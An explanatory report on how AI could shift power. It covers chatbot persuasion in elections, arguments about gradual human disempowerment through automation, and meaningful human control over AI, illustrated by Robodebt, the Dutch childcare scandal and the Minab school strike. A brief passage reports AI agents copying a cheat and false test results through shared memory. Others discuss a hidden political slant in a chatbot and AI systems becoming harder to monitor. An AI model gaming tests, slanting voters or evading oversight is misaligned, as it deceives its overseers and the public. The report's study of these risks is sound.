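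In the voting example, 80% of voters never talk to the chatbot, but they get the same government as everyone else. An election turns a change among a few users into an outcome for the whole country, even if no one else changes their mind.

Opinions might also spread from users to the people they talk to. If every ten people who switch persuade two others, who then persuade more at the same rate, the total change in vote share rises from 0.6 points to 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75 points, and the margin moves by 1.5 points. If every ten persuaded five, the original 0.6-point change would double. There would be a tipping point only if each person who switched persuaded at least one more on average, which seems unlikely where most people already have a party. The real rate is unknown because the persuasion experiments measured only the people who talked to a chatbot, not their friends or families.

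The closest evidence is that words that ChatGPT uses unusually often appear to have spread into unscripted podcasts. Listeners who never use AI may copy these words without knowing where they came from. But the podcast speakers may have used ChatGPT themselves, so their speech does not prove that the words spread from person to person.

The spread of new words is also a poor guide to the spread of opinions. Using a new word takes little effort and seldom offends anyone, so most people's threshold for adopting one is probably low, while changing political parties can mean quarrelling with one's family. Researchers could test the spread of opinions better with a design used in vaccine trials, giving a persuasive chatbot to some residents of randomly chosen towns and then surveying their neighbours.

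### From one country to the world

A small shift in one country can affect the whole world if the country is powerful enough. The American president commands a nuclear arsenal and greatly influences trade and alliances, so an election like the one in 2016 matters to people everywhere, whoever wins. If 3% of the people who talked to a chatbot switched their vote, it could have reversed the 2016 result by talking to 1.3 million people, less than 0.02% of humanity. This assumes that they all lived in the three states that decided the election and that no rival was winning voters back.

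Alternatively, one model could affect many countries at once. Suppose 40 countries hold national elections in a year, a widely used chatbot shifts the margin by 1.2 points in each, and four of the elections are close enough for that shift to matter. The chatbot would change about two results, because in the other two close elections it would probably favour the side that would have won anyway. The two changes might well offset each other internationally if the chatbot's slant varied by country, but both would push the world in the same direction if it always favoured the same kind of party.

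A slant like that would have to reach a large audience in each country and work in many languages and party systems. But a few people at one company could introduce it, or it could arise by accident in training. Outsiders could probably detect a strong and consistent slant by asking the chatbot the same questions voters ask, as the researchers in NPR's report did with seven products. A slant with an effect of one percentage point would be much harder to detect, particularly if it came from what the chatbot left out.

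Behaviour could cross borders more easily among AI agents, because copies of the same model work in many countries. Vaid warns that a shared code repository or memory could carry one agent's cheat to every other agent that reads it. The harm would depend on the work, since a false test result matters far more in power grid software than in a game. Correcting the record afterwards would help only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

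## Whether humans lose influence only once AI replaces most work

AI could reduce people's influence without changing anyone's opinions or votes, if companies and governments stopped needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen slowly, without any AI system trying to take power.

### How the argument works

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on human work and thought. A government that let its people starve would soon run out of taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

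In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, employers could ignore workers' demands, and households that had lived on wages would have less to spend. Businesses would then shift production toward what governments, other businesses and the owners of AI wanted.

Votes could come to matter less in a similar way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections still take place, but representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and had automated its army would also have less to fear from tax strikes and mutinies. In culture, AI would produce more of the stories, songs and news, so people would have less say over which ideas spread.

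Kulveit and colleagues also argue that these failures reinforce one another. AI companies could use their wealth to lobby for laws that put fewer limits on automation, and AI-written media could make those laws popular. The laws would then make the companies richer still.

### Being needed as the threshold

The argument depends on whether institutions can manage without people, not on how many people use AI or directly on how much work it does. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, suggests testing this by imagining that half of all workers stopped working. Today the economy would collapse, but with advanced enough AI nobody would miss their work.

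People's bargaining power depends on which work AI leaves to them, even when it replaces the same share. If AI did 95% of the work and only people could do the other 5%, including repairing power stations, the whole economy would stop if they stopped working. They would have far more bargaining power than if they spent that 5% painting portraits and playing live music, which the economy could carry on without.

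People can lose an important source of influence long before AI replaces most work, because the amount of automation needed to remove that influence differs between institutions. An army could replace most of its soldiers with AI while nearly everyone in the wider economy still had a job. The government would then no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

People can be needed and still have little influence. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, who had no political rights. Migrants do much of the work in the Gulf states but have little say in how those countries are run. Work gives people power mainly when they can refuse to do it, by striking or finding another employer. This weakens the premise that institutions serve people because they need their labor. People need laws, votes and unions to turn their labor into influence, and they can lose those for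 reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why refusing to use AI may not help

If a bus company becomes able to run its buses without drivers, its drivers lose bargaining power because the company has an alternative to them. Drivers who have never used AI lose as much influence this way as those who use a chatbot every day.

An employer that refuses to automate may not be able to protect its staff. If nine of ten delivery firms use AI to cut the cost of a parcel from $10 to $6, the tenth has to charge more and will probably lose its customers. Its staff then lose their jobs anyway. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the first organisations to adopt AI gain from it, which encourages their competitors to follow. Later, if a company's board tries to overrule its AI, the share price might fall because the AI had the better strategy.

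This pressure could start before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but reflect human values less well in their work, their work could come to dominate while people still hold the jobs.

Refusing to use AI works better when customers care who does the work. Few people would pay to watch robots play football, for example. If a law required all ten delivery firms to refuse, employing people would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage, at least until a foreign firm entered the market.

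### The case that people will stay necessary

Many economists expect that a few tasks only people can do will hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links", because an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest part. If AI could design unlimited houses but only people could lay bricks, the number of houses built would depend on the bricklayers.

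A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let *s* be the share of costs that goes on tasks AI then makes free and unlimited. Let σ measure how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, with 0 meaning not at all. If people's work on the other tasks stays the same and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of work that becomes free | Output if σ is 0.2 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
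|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.78 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.16 times | 100 times |

The smallest gain in the table matches an illustration in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. But the table shows how much such results depend on σ, which nobody can measure for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

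In this model, people benefit from automation. The tasks that AI performs become so cheap that almost all income goes to people who do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

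Weak links, the essential tasks that AI can't do, protect most people's influence only if most people can do them. Hundreds of millions of people could learn to care for the elderly if that were the last such task. But if the last one were maintaining the machines that make computer chips, a few thousand specialists would have enormous bargaining power and everyone else would have none. The protection may also be temporary, because companies gain the most from automating scarce and expensive work.

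### When AI can do all the essential work

Restrepo asks what would happen if every weak link did disappear. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit and that AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, which need not. If only people could do some of the bottleneck work, it would hold back growth, so some of the economy's growing computing power would go toward automating that work too. From then on, nobody could earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

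The limit on wages also limits labour's share of GDP:

maximum labour share = H / (Q + H)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the amount needed to match all human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, the brains of the world's roughly 4 billion workers perform 4 × 10^25 operations a second in total. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing power in 2025 at about 10^22.

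| Computing power compared with 2025 | Maximum labour share |
|---|---|
| The same | Over 99.9% |
| 4,000 times | 50% |
| 100,000 times | 4% |
| 1 million times | 0.4% |

Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity has recently grown by a factor of 3.4 a year. At that rate, computing power would reach 4,000 times its 2025 level in about seven years. But that would limit labour's share to 50% only if AI could by then do every task as efficiently as a brain. At the higher estimate for the brain's computing power, every row after the first would require about 100 times as much computing power.

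Workers could earn a tiny share of GDP without being poorly paid. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy, and some workers could lose even if workers as a whole gained. Restrepo also thinks that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will be more valuable in other uses.

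People could therefore keep their jobs, earn more than they do now and still have no bargaining power, because the economy would keep growing if they stopped working. Employment figures may not give early warning of disempowerment.

Replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI could use their wealth to gain overwhelming political power. They also expect a slow transition. One analysis they cite found that for some visual tasks, people would stay cheaper than computers for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

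How AI affects wages depends on assumptions that are hard to check. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that labour keeps a positive share of income if physical work takes too much computing power to automate, but the share lasts forever only if computing power stops growing or no amount of it would be enough to automate that work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks for people to move on to, but they collapse if there is a hardest task and AI learns to do it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds up the capital they need to be productive.

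### Ownership and taxes

People could have economic power without working if they owned the AI or could tax it. This is Tom Davidson's central argument in his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems don't earn wages or own property, all the income they produce goes to people. Davidson accepts that most of it would go to a small fraction of people, so he expects power to become extremely concentrated among humans rather than everyone losing it.

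Taxes could spread the income more widely, and less redistribution might be needed than people assume. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) starts from an economy in which GDP per person grows by 2% a year and labour receives 60% of GDP. If growth rose to about 3.9% a year, labour's share could fall to 50% over ten years without leaving workers worse off than they would otherwise have been. A fall to 40% would require 6.2% growth, and a fall to 30% would require 9.3%. These rates are high for a rich country, and all exceed the 2.5% that growth reaches by 2075 in Jones and Tonetti's more cautious scenario. But people remain the scarce input in that scenario, so there is less reason for labour's share to collapse.

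Such calculations do more to ease worries about poverty than worries about influence. Workers who receive 30% of a much larger economy may be richer, but they are probably easier to do without. Income from property also depends more on the state's goodwill than wages do. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if the government takes them away.

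Legal ownership or a title can outlast real power. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, mentions the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads, but they are a weaker comparison because they didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled during a revolution. In both examples, power passed to other humans rather than to AI.

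### Votes and the comparison with oil states

Retired people are the best everyday evidence that votes can protect those who don't work. In most democracies they receive pensions and healthcare and have considerable political influence. But these states still depend on the loyalty of younger workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No state has ever been able to do without human workers, so there is no evidence of how long votes would protect people in one that could.

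States that live on oil revenue are the closest comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly prosperous and get free public healthcare and schooling.

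The Gulf states are evidence for a narrower worry. Their rulers have shared the oil money generously, partly to keep people content, but citizens can't vote them out if they stop sharing it. Norway has more oil per person than most producers but remains a democracy. It had strong parties, courts and unions before it found oil in 1969, which suggests that countries should secure people's political power before AI income arrives.

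Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic, since many oil states were authoritarian before they found oil. The comparison may also understate the danger from AI, because an oil state still needs people to teach, run ministries and serve in the army, even if some must come from abroad.

### Whether failures in one system spread to the others

Critics usually answer that one system can repair another. If workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies. If the state stops responding to citizens, public opinion can force it to. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by Kulveit, calls this a shell game. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but reduced reliance on people weakens all the systems at once, and each answer puts more strain on the system meant to help. For example, people have more to gain from capturing a state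 that has to provide everyone's income.

Kulveit's reply shows that one can't defend the economy by assuming a healthy state. It doesn't show that the economy, the state and culture will all fail, because each can also help keep the others healthy. For example, voters who still have power can tax AI companies, and the money can support independent media and unions. Whether the three strengthen or weaken each other probably depends on whether people act before they have lost much influence.

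Culture is the hardest of the three to judge. Until now, an idea that stopped its followers from working or having children tended to die out with them. Davidson finds it convincing that this limit would disappear if AI could support and spread such ideas. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might never notice the change. Culture shapes what people want, so a harmful shift could feel like an ordinary change of taste.

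Davidson replies that people would still be the audience, and if they had most of the money, AI companies would have to please them. Davidson also argues that people manipulated by AI would do visibly badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. This seems too optimistic, because many people already spend more time on their phones than they want to. But the claim in *Memetic Capture* is hard to test if neither people's complaints nor their contentment would count against it. Researchers could start to test it by randomly giving some communities less AI-made media and comparing what people there and elsewhere come to value.

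### What the labour market shows in 2026

American workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series covers businesses outside farming and began in 1947. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use is a different measure, so the difference between the two figures does not show a decline since their paper appeared.

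Most of the decline in US workers' labour share came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports a share of 63.9% in early 2000, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 percentage points were lost before ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the long decline largely to weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

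Hiring has been weak. UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* reports that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026. But unemployment was 4.2%, and the number of foreign-born workers had fallen by more than a million since January 2025, so part of the slowdown may reflect a shortage of workers. McGeever's *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* notes that Amazon and other large companies are dismissing tens of thousands of people, but nobody knows how many of these cuts are due to AI. Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while companies adopt it, which would be painful but would leave most jobs in place.

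None of these figures measures whether institutions could do without people. Better early signs would be:

- Strikes stop hurting employers, because output hardly falls when staff walk out.
- Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of from workers.
- Officials or managers who overrule an AI system can no longer keep the service running.
- Armies and police forces can act without many people who might refuse an order.
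- Businesses sell mainly to one another and to a few rich owners.

By most of these signs, people still seem to be needed. The American federal government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, much of it from wages. Only 2% of the AI uses that British financial firms reported in 2024 involved fully autonomous decisions. Even at OpenAI, where agents work more hours than the human researchers, people had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. The last sign is the most worrying, because McGeever writes that the wealthiest Americans may already account for the bulk of household spending, though inequality of that kind can grow without AI.

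### Whether people could reverse the loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If labour's share of income fell close to zero, that alone would meet neither condition as long as voters could still change the government and the government could still control AI.

Davidson thinks people could respond as the problem emerged. A slow loss of influence would give them years to understand what was happening, with AI to help them, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could resist. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have strong reasons to protect their own power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe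 caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people intend. The guess applies to a world in which researchers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI.

He also tries to build the strongest case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. The case is a scenario in which about 20 leading companies and several rival groups of countries compete. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people. Whoever uses the systems most freely gets ahead, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them that way. People who want truthful AI and tighter control become a shrinking minority. Each competitor gives up a little human influence to stay ahead of the others, though nobody decides that humans should lose it.

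A slow change is easier to respond to only if people notice it while they still have the power to act. In Poland in 1980, striking shipyard workers forced a communist government to recognise an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government crushed the union the following year, but more strikes in 1988 helped push the government to negotiate, and it lost power in 1989. People whose work was no longer needed could not apply pressure by striking. They would depend on votes that the government still respected, or on owners and officials who chose to help them.

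The process might also never finish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could stop automation halfway and give people time to recover. Some loss of control might also be welcome. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than people do, and 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia. It would still matter whether people could change their minds later, because they could be wrong about how benevolent the AI was.

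## What meaningful human control over an AI system requires

People can take back what they have handed to AI only if they still control it. Lawmakers and companies often try to keep that control by having a person, called a "human in the loop", make or approve each important decision. This is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Whether it works depends on what that person can know and change.

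### From weapons to two conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of that debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack.

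Critics of these weapons feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills someone and no person is properly to blame. The commander could not have predicted what the machine would do, and the programmer never chose the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, answered with a definition that can apply to cars and public services as well as weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) gives its two conditions, both of which a system has to meet:

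- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: its behaviour, abilities and possible effects lead back to at least one person who designs or works with it, and who understands it both technically and morally.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the reasons changed. Suppose a delivery robot pauses for ten seconds at a crossing while a child walks past. The robot is tracking the reason that matters if it pauses because the child is there and would have driven on had the road been empty. If a timer makes it pause for ten seconds on every trip, it isn't tracking anyone's safety and may hit a child who takes eleven seconds to cross.

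Neither condition requires a person to make each decision. A lift meets both without anyone approving every stop, because it goes where its passengers ask, stays still while its doors are open, and has engineers who understand it and answer for its safety.

According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said little about whose reasons a system must track, beyond requiring that they be human. This matters to people who never use the system, because it could respond perfectly to the reasons of the company that runs it and ignore everyone else's.

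*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two refinements. The first, from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, separates reasons by how close they are to the action. For example, a driver wants to brake now and also wants everyone to get home alive, and a system can follow the first reason perfectly but still fail the second. The second refinement counts only the reasons people ought to act on, whether or not those reasons motivate them. On that view, a program that does exactly what a dishonest employer wants is not under meaningful control. This gives non-users more protection but makes control harder to measure, since people disagree about what they ought to do.

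### Approval, supervision, accountability and the off switch

A benefits agency might use a program that flags people as likely fraudsters and stops their payments. Its staff could have several powers over the program without controlling it.

An officer might have to approve each decision to stop a payment. If the screen shows only a name and a risk score, the officer can't tell a fraudster from a family whose forms were lost in the post, so the approval adds no knowledge to the decision.

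A supervisor might watch the program and step in when something looks wrong, but this helps only with errors the supervisor can recognize. Monitoring the most advanced systems is also getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Someone might be held accountable after a mistake. That prospect gives the agency a reason to be careful, but the family has already missed its rent by then. The blame may also fall on the wrong person. *Human-controllable AI* notes that if the operator is not at fault, responsibility may pass to designers who failed to understand their own system.

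An off switch is the crudest of these powers. A manager can't use it to restore one family's payment while the program keeps running for everyone else, and may hesitate to use it at all when thousands of claims are waiting.

### How much a human reviewer can catch

A person who has to check 1,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 28.8 seconds for each. If 2% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, ten errors get through every day, or 2,500 in a working year of 250 days.

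The reviewer can also make new errors by overruling decisions that were right. Since 980 of the 1,000 are right, even a low rate of mistaken overruling can undo the benefit:

| Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions the reviewer overrules | Wrong outcomes per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 |
| 50% | None | 10 |
| 50% | 1% | About 20 |
| 90% | 0.1% | About 3 |

A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so a long run of correct approvals is weak evidence of careful checking. More time would help, but spending ten minutes on each case would require 21 reviewers instead of one, and an agency that automated to save money may not want to hire them.

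Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies may make matters worse, because they legitimize faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid blame. Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations.

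One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either unaltered advice or advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 85% with the unaltered advice and 73% with the planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

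If the whole drop came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on those cases. The doctors therefore caught some of the errors, but they had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its answers critically. A warning about automation bias is unlikely to do more than that training did. The trial was small, and the doctors worked from written cases, without a patient whose symptoms might have made them doubt the advice.

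Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their assessments were correct, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

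Some human reviewers still have time, independent information and the authority to disagree, and they may catch many errors. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. Walter similarly argues for relying on human monitors only for uses where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

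### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government tried to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients through a scheme known as Robodebt. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The program divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with the reported income. Unless the recipient could explain the difference, often with payslips from years before, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

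Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The program spreads her A$13,000 evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 of income while on benefits.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand and could ask employers for records. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. It shifted the work of checking from officials to the recipients, who had to prove that they did not owe the money.

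Throughout the scheme, there were people with the power to stop it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts that rested on it. An appeal against those rulings would have tested the scheme in open court, but the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The government gave up relying on averages alone only in November 2019, five years after the lawyers' warning, when it was about to lose a court case.

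By then the scheme had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to refund what people had paid. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism", having heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

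The program used no advanced technology, and anyone in the department could have understood how it worked. It tracked one of the government's reasons, recovering money, but not whether the person owed any. A wrong average that would have done little harm in a spreadsheet went into a demand from the state. The state issued these demands at about 50 times the old pace, and a recipient who had lost an old payslip had little defence.

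### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials still looked at individual cases, which Australian officials had largely stopped doing. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see the reasons for the scores, so they began each review knowing only that something was supposed to be wrong.

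A small mistake could then ruin a family, because the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. If parents had received €10,000 and could not prove that they had paid a €500 contribution, they might have to repay all €10,000. Many fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand children from affected families went into care, although nobody has established how many of those placements resulted from the scandal.

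Officials first estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, and have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. The highest administrative court, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, abandoned it in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Many families were still waiting for full compensation years later.

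The model accounts for only part of this. Investigators had accused parents before it existed, sometimes suspecting everyone who used a particular childcare agency, and the repayment rule came from how officials and judges read the law. Some families would have escaped suspicion without the model, but many more would have escaped ruin without the rule. Still, the tax authority had a person review the cases the model selected, as many oversight policies recommend, and that person didn't know the reasons for the score and had little freedom to be lenient.

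### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 156 to the 168 reported by Iranian state media. There is no final tally, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

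The school, open since 2016, stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* describes the September report of a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission pointed to a dividing wall, school signs, murals and playgrounds, all of which outsiders could have known about before the attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that their failure to update their records and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The report has no legal force, and the US State Department rejects it.

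American forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals, for officers who plan attacks. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target.

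*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong, based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. An old intelligence record still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but entered them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Staff fed the uncorrected record into Maven, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours, as in earlier conflicts, to minutes. Some staff expected it to warn them about outdated information.

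The officials also described cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. The team at Central Command, which ran the operation, went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school. If that one person had checked 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, they would have had 28.8 seconds for each, the same as for each benefit claim in the earlier example.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, emphasizes human error instead. Former military officials said that the base was probably on a list that people had built up over decades, and that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images. AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new images, or even searching the web, could have revealed the school. The two accounts agree that the record was outdated and differ mainly over how far reliance on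 AI made people less likely to question it.

Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies and has already found some, according to a person familiar with the matter. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* describes an interview in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he did not know what role Claude had played. He thought the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had probably been followed.

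The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. It has not disclosed who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, what Claude contributed, or how Maven came to recommend the school. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school independently.

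### Whether a human final decision is enough

Even if Amodei is right that a person approved the strike on Minab, the tracking condition still failed. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the strike was consistent with the nearest human reason, which was to hit the chosen target. It was not consistent with the more distant reason for checking targets at all, which is to avoid killing civilians. The person would probably have rejected the strike if the record had described the site correctly, but they had only the record to go on, and it no longer matched the site.

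Tracing is harder to judge because so much remains secret. It requires one person who properly understood the system, and the Pentagon may have had one, but the officials' account suggests that many of those involved did not understand it properly. Each group could reasonably believe that somebody else was checking. Some staff relied on Maven to catch outdated information, while its maker says that this was never its purpose. Amodei, whose company built one of the models in Maven, could not say how the military had used that model.

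Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't meet either condition by itself. It can help to meet both if the person has current information from a separate source, time to use it, and the freedom to refuse. Removing AI would not guarantee any of these. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with little or no AI involved, killing 290 people, and investigations blamed human error. The two conditions apply to people and machines working together, so an outdated record maintained by people weakens control just as a faulty program would.

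AI can still weaken the human role in decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the project that produced Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves them to make more decisions rather than better ones. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, commanders can't know whether their tools increase or reduce mistakes.

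### Designing control in

Many engineers and philosophers think these failures call for better design rather than less automation. *Meaningful human control* proposes that designers aim for four properties. Designers should state the morally serious situations in which a system may operate. The people and the AI should represent the situation in compatible ways. Nobody should bear more responsibility than their real power over the system allows. Every action of the AI should be clearly linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it. Maven at Minab appears to have lacked at least the second property, since some of its users were wrong about what it checked.

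Aviation offers the best evidence that such design can work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who use collision-avoidance systems. When two airliners with the standard system come dangerously close, their computers exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then have a few seconds to act.

The rules once left some doubt about whether pilots should follow their collision avoidance system or an air traffic controller when the two disagreed. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the system told one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other plane was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller was handling the airspace alone, with some of his equipment out of service,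 and didn't know what the system had told the pilots. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it.

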